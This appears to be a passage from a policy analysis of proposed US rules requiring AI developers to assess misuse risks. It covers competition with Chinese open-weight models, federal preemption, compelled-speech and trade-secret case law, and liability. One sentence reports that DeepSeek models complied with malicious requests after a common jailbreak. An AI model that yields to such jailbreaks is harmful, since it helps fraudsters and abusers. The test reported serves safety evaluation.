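The usual competition argument is that safety paperwork takes time American companies need to compete with China. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* says the Hawley–Blumenthal bill would consume "time and resources that could otherwise go to maintaining American AI dominance". It also quotes Ball calling the bill "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI".

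Delay could cost more than paperwork. A developer with $5 billion in yearly revenue takes in about $410 million every 30 days. It wouldn't lose all of that while a new model awaited approval, because customers would keep paying for the old one. But even a tenth, $41 million, is 50 times Wan's highest estimate for the Commerce rule. A misuse duty should therefore let companies release most hosted products as soon as they finish their own assessments, and reserve waiting periods for releases they can't reverse.

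AI companies disagree about how much outside review they would accept. OpenAI's blueprint accepts mandatory government tests but not a government veto, while Anthropic's would let the government block a model that fails. SIIA told Commerce that outside evaluators "are not typically in a position" to decide whether a model is suitable for release. The leading companies' support for regulation is welcome, but it is little evidence of what regulation would cost everyone else. The leading companies can afford that cost more easily than their challengers can, and may not mind having this advantage.

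Chinese open-weight models make the competition argument more serious. In November 2026, two House committees published a joint report on American companies' use of these models. Its findings include that the models are already widely used, that much of this use is hard to track, and that the United States has no open-weight alternative at the price and performance customers want (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) names Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, as the report's main examples.

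Airbnb runs customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen models, which help with about 80,000 exchanges a day between the company and its guests and hosts. DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models and thinks replacing one of them could take six months. Both companies told investigators that they had no contracts with Chinese developers and had paid them nothing, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026).

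American safety rules can't have caused much of the shift to Chinese models, because companies chose those models while no federal law required developers to assess anything. The committees attribute the trend to cost, customization and performance. Still, a badly designed assessment requirement could make it worse. A developer that gives its weights away earns nothing from each download, so it has less money for testing than a company that sells access. The two committee chairmen want more American open-weight models. Congress could pay to test those models for misuse, which would cost little compared with training them.

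Foreign models also weaken the law's effect on crime. If an American company turns a scammer away, he can download a Chinese model, and no American official can make its developer file an assessment. Dozens of models can write adequate scam messages, so a duty on American developers alone might prevent very little of this fraud. It should do more to prevent crimes by people with no technical skill. A man who wants a fake nude photograph of his neighbor will probably use the easiest app he can find, and he may give up if his only option is to install a model at home.

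The law could also reach further than the objection implies, because Congress could require American companies to assess their AI services even when the underlying models are foreign. Airbnb runs its Chinese models on servers in the United States, and an American company could build a voice-cloning service the same way. Without such a requirement, businesses could avoid assessments by choosing a foreign model, the opposite of what the House chairmen want.

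The government itself would have to test models that people download directly. CAISI tested DeepSeek's models in 2025 and found them much more likely than American models to comply with malicious requests after a common jailbreak. It could also test whether the most popular foreign models assist with fraud or produce sexual images, and American developers could use the results as part of their baseline. The House report warns that ordinary evaluations may miss some of the ways Chinese models behave differently, which is a reason to use better tests on both Chinese and American models.

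### One national rule or a federal minimum

Industry groups are most united on preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. In June 2026 TechNet, which represents technology executives, welcomed the Great American AI Act draft as a step toward national rules that avoid "a patchwork of conflicting state regulation". The draft would have blocked some state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It still drew opposition from industry, civil society and labor groups (Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*). When the FRONTIER Act followed in July, TechNet praised the idea of a federal framework and promised to keep talking to the sponsors but didn't endorse the bill.

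In 2025, the US Chamber of Commerce supported a long moratorium on state AI laws, arguing that a patchwork of such laws would "hit the hardest on small businesses". Its statement appears in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support*. The Senate then rejected the moratorium by 99 votes to 1.

The patchwork of state laws is less of a problem for the most capable models than the Chamber suggests. The Future of Privacy Forum found that the California and New York laws have the same scope apart from a few qualifiers, and neither covers small businesses. The Chamber's argument is stronger for systems that could be used for ordinary crime. If ten states each required the voice-cloning company to write a separate assessment, and consultants charged $17,760 for each, the total would be almost 6% of the company's revenue.

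Safety groups want Congress to set minimum standards that states can exceed. On September 16, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organizations, including Consumer Reports and the conservative Institute for Family Studies, wrote to Senate leaders. They asked for binding standards set by the government and mandatory independent audits, and urged Congress not to "eliminate strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards".

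Ball's draft bill shows how such an exchange could leave developers with no duty to publish assessments of common crimes. It would require only the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, and those would have to cover only catastrophes. For three years, it would bar states from making developers disclose "safety or impact assessments". During that time, neither state nor federal law would have required the voice-cloning company to publish a misuse assessment. The FRONTIER Act's preemption is narrower and would probably leave states free to act on fraud.

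Congress could give companies most of what they reasonably want without creating that gap. It could displace state assessment rules only for the crimes the federal duty covers, and only once the federal regulator is accepting assessments. It could also require every state to accept the federal form. A state that wanted to know more about voice scams could then ask the company for an extra page without making it start again.

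## Legal objections about speech, trade secrets and liability

If Congress requires impact assessments, companies can challenge the requirement in court. Trade groups and companies have already challenged state disclosure laws as forced speech and as a seizure of trade secrets, with some success on speech and little so far on trade secrets. Even if judges upheld the federal requirement, companies could still object that writing down which crimes they expect creates evidence for anyone who later sues them.

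### How courts review compelled speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. In 1977 the Supreme Court held that New Hampshire couldn't punish a driver for covering the motto "Live Free or Die" on his license plate. Companies have this protection too, but governments still require many disclosures from them, such as food labels and accident reports, and courts uphold most of these requirements. How closely a judge examines a requirement depends mainly on what the company must say.

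| Level of review | What it covers | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
| Zauderer test | Factual, uncontroversial statements about a company's goods or services | A reasonable link to a legitimate aim, without an undue burden |
| Intermediate scrutiny | Other commercial speech | A substantial interest, which the law directly advances without going further than necessary |
| Strict scrutiny | Most other compelled speech, including opinions on public controversies | A compelling interest, and no less restrictive way to serve it |

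The lenient test is named after a 1985 case in which the Supreme Court let Ohio require a lawyer who advertised "no fee" cases to disclose that clients who lost might still owe costs. Governments usually win under that test but lose under strict scrutiny. The levels of scrutiny are settled law, but no court has decided which one applies to a misuse assessment.

### NetChoice v. Bonta

The most threatening precedent concerns California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act of 2022. Before offering an online service that children were likely to use, a business had to write an impact assessment covering eight subjects, including whether the design could expose children to "harmful, or potentially harmful" content. The business then had to plan how to reduce the risks before any child used the service, and to show the assessment to the state's attorney general on request. Intentional violations could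 cost $7,500 per child. NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, sued, and a trial judge blocked the whole law.

In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, kept the assessment duty blocked because the judges thought it forced companies to give opinions. California replied that a company could measure the risk without taking a view on what was harmful, and gave the example of a student who researches eating disorders for school and then sees more content about them. The judges answered that a company can't call that a risk until it decides which content about eating disorders harms children, a question people disagree about.

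The judges also objected that the duty to reduce the risks turned companies into censors for the state, since companies could comply most easily by removing lawful material. The assessments were confidential, but the judges held that the First Amendment can apply even when only the government reads a statement. They applied strict scrutiny and found that California had less restrictive options, such as encouraging voluntary filters, educating parents and enforcing existing criminal laws.

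The ruling was preliminary. It found that NetChoice would probably win, but it leaves Congress some room to require impact assessments. The judges wrote that making businesses measure and disclose "certain types of risks" to the government "might not create a problem". They objected because the risk in this case was that children would see speech the state disliked.

The case returned in March 2026, and the court let much of the rest of the law take effect. It still blocked provisions that relied on phrases it found too vague, such as "materially detrimental", according to *Ninth Circuit Deals Another Blow to Big Tech's Campaign for Broad Immunity* (2026) by EPIC, which had supported California in the case. The assessment duty also remains blocked.

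### Later rulings on disclosure

Less than three weeks after the 2024 decision, another Ninth Circuit panel ruled against California in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024). A state law required social media companies to report twice a year on whether and how they defined hate speech, extremism, misinformation and other categories, with penalties of up to $15,000 per violation per day. California called this a transparency measure, but the judges asked, "transparency into what?" They reasoned that even if a company's terms of service are commercial speech, its views on what counts as hate speech are not. California did not argue that the law could survive strict scrutiny.

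A third Ninth Circuit panel was more receptive to mandatory reporting in *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (2025). Oregon requires drug companies to explain certain price increases to a state agency, which publishes the reports except for trade secrets. The majority treated the reports as commercial speech and upheld the requirement. It also approvingly described the lenient review that the Eighth and D.C. Circuits give to reports companies file with an agency. Judge Carlos Bea dissented on the speech issue because he thought explaining a pricing strategy wasn't commercial speech.

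The drug industry has asked the Supreme Court to take the case, now called PhRMA v. O'Day, and xAI has filed a brief. In June 2026 the justices asked the federal government for its views, as Moreno (2026) reported in *Justices Seek Solicitor General's Views On Drug Pricing Law*.

The first ruling on an AI disclosure law came in March 2026. California's AB 2013 requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. xAI sued to block the law, but Judge Jesus Bernal refused. He found that the summaries were probably commercial speech, since they help people compare AI products, and applied intermediate scrutiny. But he saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win on its speech claim, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026). The appeals court heard the case on November 18 and had not published a decision by November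 28, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026). The law remains in force in the meantime.

### Three versions of the duty

A duty to report test results is the legally safest version. The finding that 58% of listeners mistook a cloned voice for the real speaker is a fact about a product, and a bank or a customer could use it. A court would probably apply the Zauderer test or intermediate scrutiny, and the duty should survive either. The voice-cloning company might call the figure controversial because it makes the product look dangerous, but cigarette makers have had little success with that argument. The Supreme Court recently left in place decisions upholding graphic health warnings as factual, as Sokhansanj (2026) explains in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*.

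It is less clear how a court would treat volunteers who give a model's weights away. They have nothing to sell, so the term "commercial speech" does not fit their report well.

Requiring an opinion on likely crimes is riskier. The government would have two good answers to the NetChoice decision: Congress has already defined fraud and extortion, so the company wouldn't have to decide what counts as harm, and neither crime is protected speech. But the company would still have to forecast how many people will commit them, and a range of $1.6 million to $20 million is not purely factual. A court might compare the forecast to Oregon's price explanations, since both are a company's account of its own product. That comparison seems better, but Judge Bea's dissent shows that a judge could reject it.

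A duty to assess listed federal offenses has a fair chance of surviving a legal challenge, but a duty to assess "disinformation" or "harmful content" would probably fail. Congress could also ask for the calculation and its inputs without asking whether the company considers the result acceptable.

The strength of the speech objection also depends on which safeguard a law requires. Identity checks apply to all customers, regardless of what they want to say. A rule that voice-cloning software must refuse to imitate politicians would block satire as well as fraud, so judges would examine it much more closely. They may first have to decide whether a model's output is speech at all. In 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a chatbot, a federal judge in Florida declined to say that it was.

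Confidential filing is of limited help, because the assessments in NetChoice were confidential too. It would help more in the Eighth and D.C. circuits, though a company could also bring its challenge there if it thought the judges were sympathetic. Under current rulings, the most defensible design has companies report to an agency, which then publishes the facts itself. The Supreme Court could change this if it takes the Oregon case, because SCOTUSblog's *PhRMA v. O'Day* (2026) lists how courts should review government reporting requirements as one of the two questions.

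Congress should also put the forecast and the test results in separate sections, with a clause saying that each stands if a court strikes down the other. California's children's law had no such clause, and several provisions tied to the assessment duty fell with it.

### Trade secrets

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property that it takes for public use. In Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto (1984), the Supreme Court held that this requirement can apply to trade secrets. Monsanto had given the EPA health and safety data in order to sell pesticides, and it objected when Congress let the agency disclose the data and use them to evaluate rivals' applications.

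Whether disclosure was a taking depended on the law in force when Monsanto submitted each set of data. Before October 1972, the pesticide law did not guarantee confidentiality, so Monsanto couldn't reasonably have expected it. From then until the end of September 1978, the law guaranteed secrecy for data that a company had marked as trade secrets, so disclosing those data could be a taking. After that, Congress had announced new terms, and a company that still chose to file accepted them in exchange for permission to sell. The Court said that even where there was a taking, Monsanto could sue for compensation but could not stop the disclosure.

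This much is settled, but it is still unclear how far the last part of the reasoning applies. In 2015 the Court refused to apply it to raisin growers, because selling raisins isn't a special government benefit and raisins, unlike pesticides, aren't dangerous. Supporters of a misuse duty would say that a voice cloner is more like a pesticide than a raisin, and a developer would reply that nobody has ever needed permission to sell software.

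A federal duty should cover only systems released after it takes effect, which is an easy way for Congress to lower the legal risk. AB 2013 covers models released since 2022, including those released before the law existed, and Sokhansanj thinks this could strengthen xAI's claim.

Most of a misuse assessment wouldn't qualify as a trade secret. The information has to be valuable because others don't know it, and any customer can find out how convincing a voice clone sounds. Unpublished training methods and the signals that flag a suspicious account are more likely to qualify. xAI told the court that AB 2013 would "eviscerate" trade secret protection, according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026), but Judge Bernal found its claims too general. xAI hadn't shown that its datasets were unusual, and OpenAI and Anthropic had already published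 their summaries.

Confidential filing considerably weakens the trade-secret objection, because a secret disclosed only to a regulator keeps most of its value. But it also creates the kind of promise that protected the data Monsanto submitted in the 1970s. If Congress guarantees secrecy and an official later publishes the file, the government may owe compensation. The statute therefore has to specify from the start which parts officials may release, and when. Redactions that expire after a year would be much safer legally if companies knew about the expiry before they filed.

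Oregon's more aggressive law lets the state publish even genuine trade secrets when the public interest requires it. A trial judge called that a taking, but all three appeals judges disagreed. According to the court's summary in the Ninth Circuit's decision, Judge Bea pointed out that Oregon's trade secret law had long contained a public-interest exception, so companies there couldn't expect absolute protection. In its petition, the industry also asks whether companies in "highly regulated" industries can have any such expectations. Even if they can't, it would be hard to describe AI developers as highly regulated today.

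### Evidence against its author

Suppose the voice-cloning company records in its file that identity checks would cost $200,000 a year and save victims $3.45 million, and that it decided against them. A scammer then uses the tool to rob a grandmother, and she sues the company for negligence. American judges often ask whether a precaution would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent, and she can use the company's own figures to show that the checks would have.

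The assessment would also help a plaintiff show that the crime was foreseeable. Courts have traditionally hesitated to hold one party liable for a crime that someone else chose to commit, but they hesitate less when the crime was foreseeable. A competitor that never wrote an assessment could at least claim that it didn't foresee the crime.

A victim who sues could still lose. In many states, negligence law doesn't compensate strangers for purely financial losses, so a woman whose neighbor made fake nude photographs of her might have a stronger case than a fraud victim. Foreseeing a crime also wouldn't be enough to make the company an accomplice. In 2023 the Supreme Court ruled that Twitter hadn't aided a terrorist attack just by knowing that terrorists used its service, and it took a similar view of gunmakers in 2025.

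Other countries may be stricter. In *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers*, Mojica-Hanke, Goger and colleagues (2026) examine German law on sexual images of children. They conclude that the individuals responsible for a model can be criminally liable for supporting a user's offense if they acted with at least conditional intent, which roughly means they saw the result as possible and accepted it. A candid assessment could be evidence of such intent, although good content moderation would count in the provider's favor.

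Congress may also make it easier to sue AI developers. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin introduced in 2025, would make developers liable when their failure to take reasonable care causes harm, according to Reason.

Plaintiffs are already using AI companies' statements against them. On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen and other advocacy groups sued five leading AI companies to halt further development, as reported in LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). Their complaint cites company leaders' warnings that the technology could threaten humanity. The suit may well fail, and lawyers were doubtful about the idea when Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* raised it in September. But even a failed suit gives a company's lawyers reason to be careful about what the company puts in writing. A forecast with dollar figures for one product would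 be far more useful to a plaintiff than a chief executive's general warnings, so the safe course is to write only that the product "could potentially be misused."

### Privilege, safe harbors and penalties

A legal privilege would keep the assessment out of court. Congress created a similar privilege after it began requiring states, in the 1970s, to list their most dangerous stretches of road. The states feared that crash victims would use the lists against them, so Congress barred lawyers from obtaining the lists or using them as evidence. The Supreme Court upheld the privilege in 2003 but read it narrowly, so victims can still get ordinary police accident reports.

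A similar privilege would remove most of the reason for writing vague assessments, but it would protect the company that rejected the $200,000 checks as well as the company that adopted them. Publication would also weaken the privilege, since a lawyer who can't present an assessment to a jury can still read it and find the same facts elsewhere.

A safe harbor would be narrower, because companies would have to qualify for it. Under a weak version in California's children's law, a business that had substantially complied with the assessment rules got 90 days to fix a violation before the state could sue. Securities law has a stronger version. Since 1995, investors generally haven't been able to sue a company over a wrong forecast if the forecast came with meaningful warnings, or if they can't prove that the company knew it was false. This approach suits misuse assessments well, because an honest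 company will often be wrong about how many scammers it attracts. But deciding whether a company was honest could take as long as the lawsuit the safe harbor was meant to prevent.

Another way to encourage frank assessments is to penalize omissions. Suppose a frank assessment would add $500,000 to the voice-cloning company's expected legal costs, and the regulator catches one omission in five. The penalty would have to exceed $2.5 million before omitting the risk cost more than disclosing it. A fine that large could close a company with $3 million in revenue, so for small firms it would be better to catch more omissions than to raise the fine. Fining a company for failing to express an opinion would also bring back the First Amendment problem, though fining it for hiding a test result probably wouldn't.

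The best approach is probably for courts to bar victims from using a company's honest estimate of future crime to prove negligence, but let them use its test results and evidence that it turned down a cheap safeguard. The law would penalize companies for hiding either. Companies would still have some reason to be vague about the safeguards they rejected, but the law could require them to answer a fixed list of questions about common safeguards.

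### What an agency would need from Congress

An agency has only the powers Congress gives it, and no existing statute clearly supports a general duty to assess AI systems for misuse. The FTC's powers come closest. It can order companies to answer written questions, which would be enough for a study of voice-cloning companies next year. It can also act against unfair or deceptive practices. In 2024 it proposed to ban companies from supplying tools that they know, or have reason to know, scammers are using to impersonate people. An assessment would help to show what a company had reason to know.

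Permanently requiring a whole industry to test products before release is a much bigger step. The Supreme Court held in 2022 that agencies need clear authorization from Congress for decisions of great economic and political significance, and in 2024 it told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. A rule that rested on the word "unfair" would be easy to challenge on these grounds, and the Commerce Department's use of the Defense Production Act for AI reports was open to the same challenge.

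The statute should therefore name the agency, the offenses, the kinds of products and the records officials can demand. It should also say whether officials can prescribe tests, publish results or delay a release, since a court is unlikely to read those powers into general language. Congress can leave details to the agency, including updates to the list of covered products, as long as it gives the agency a principle to follow. The Supreme Court reaffirmed that rule in 2025.

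In 2024 the Supreme Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission couldn't impose penalties for fraud through in-house judges, because the accused had a right to a jury. A penalty for a misleading assessment closely resembles a penalty for fraud, so an agency seeking one would probably have to prove its case in federal court.
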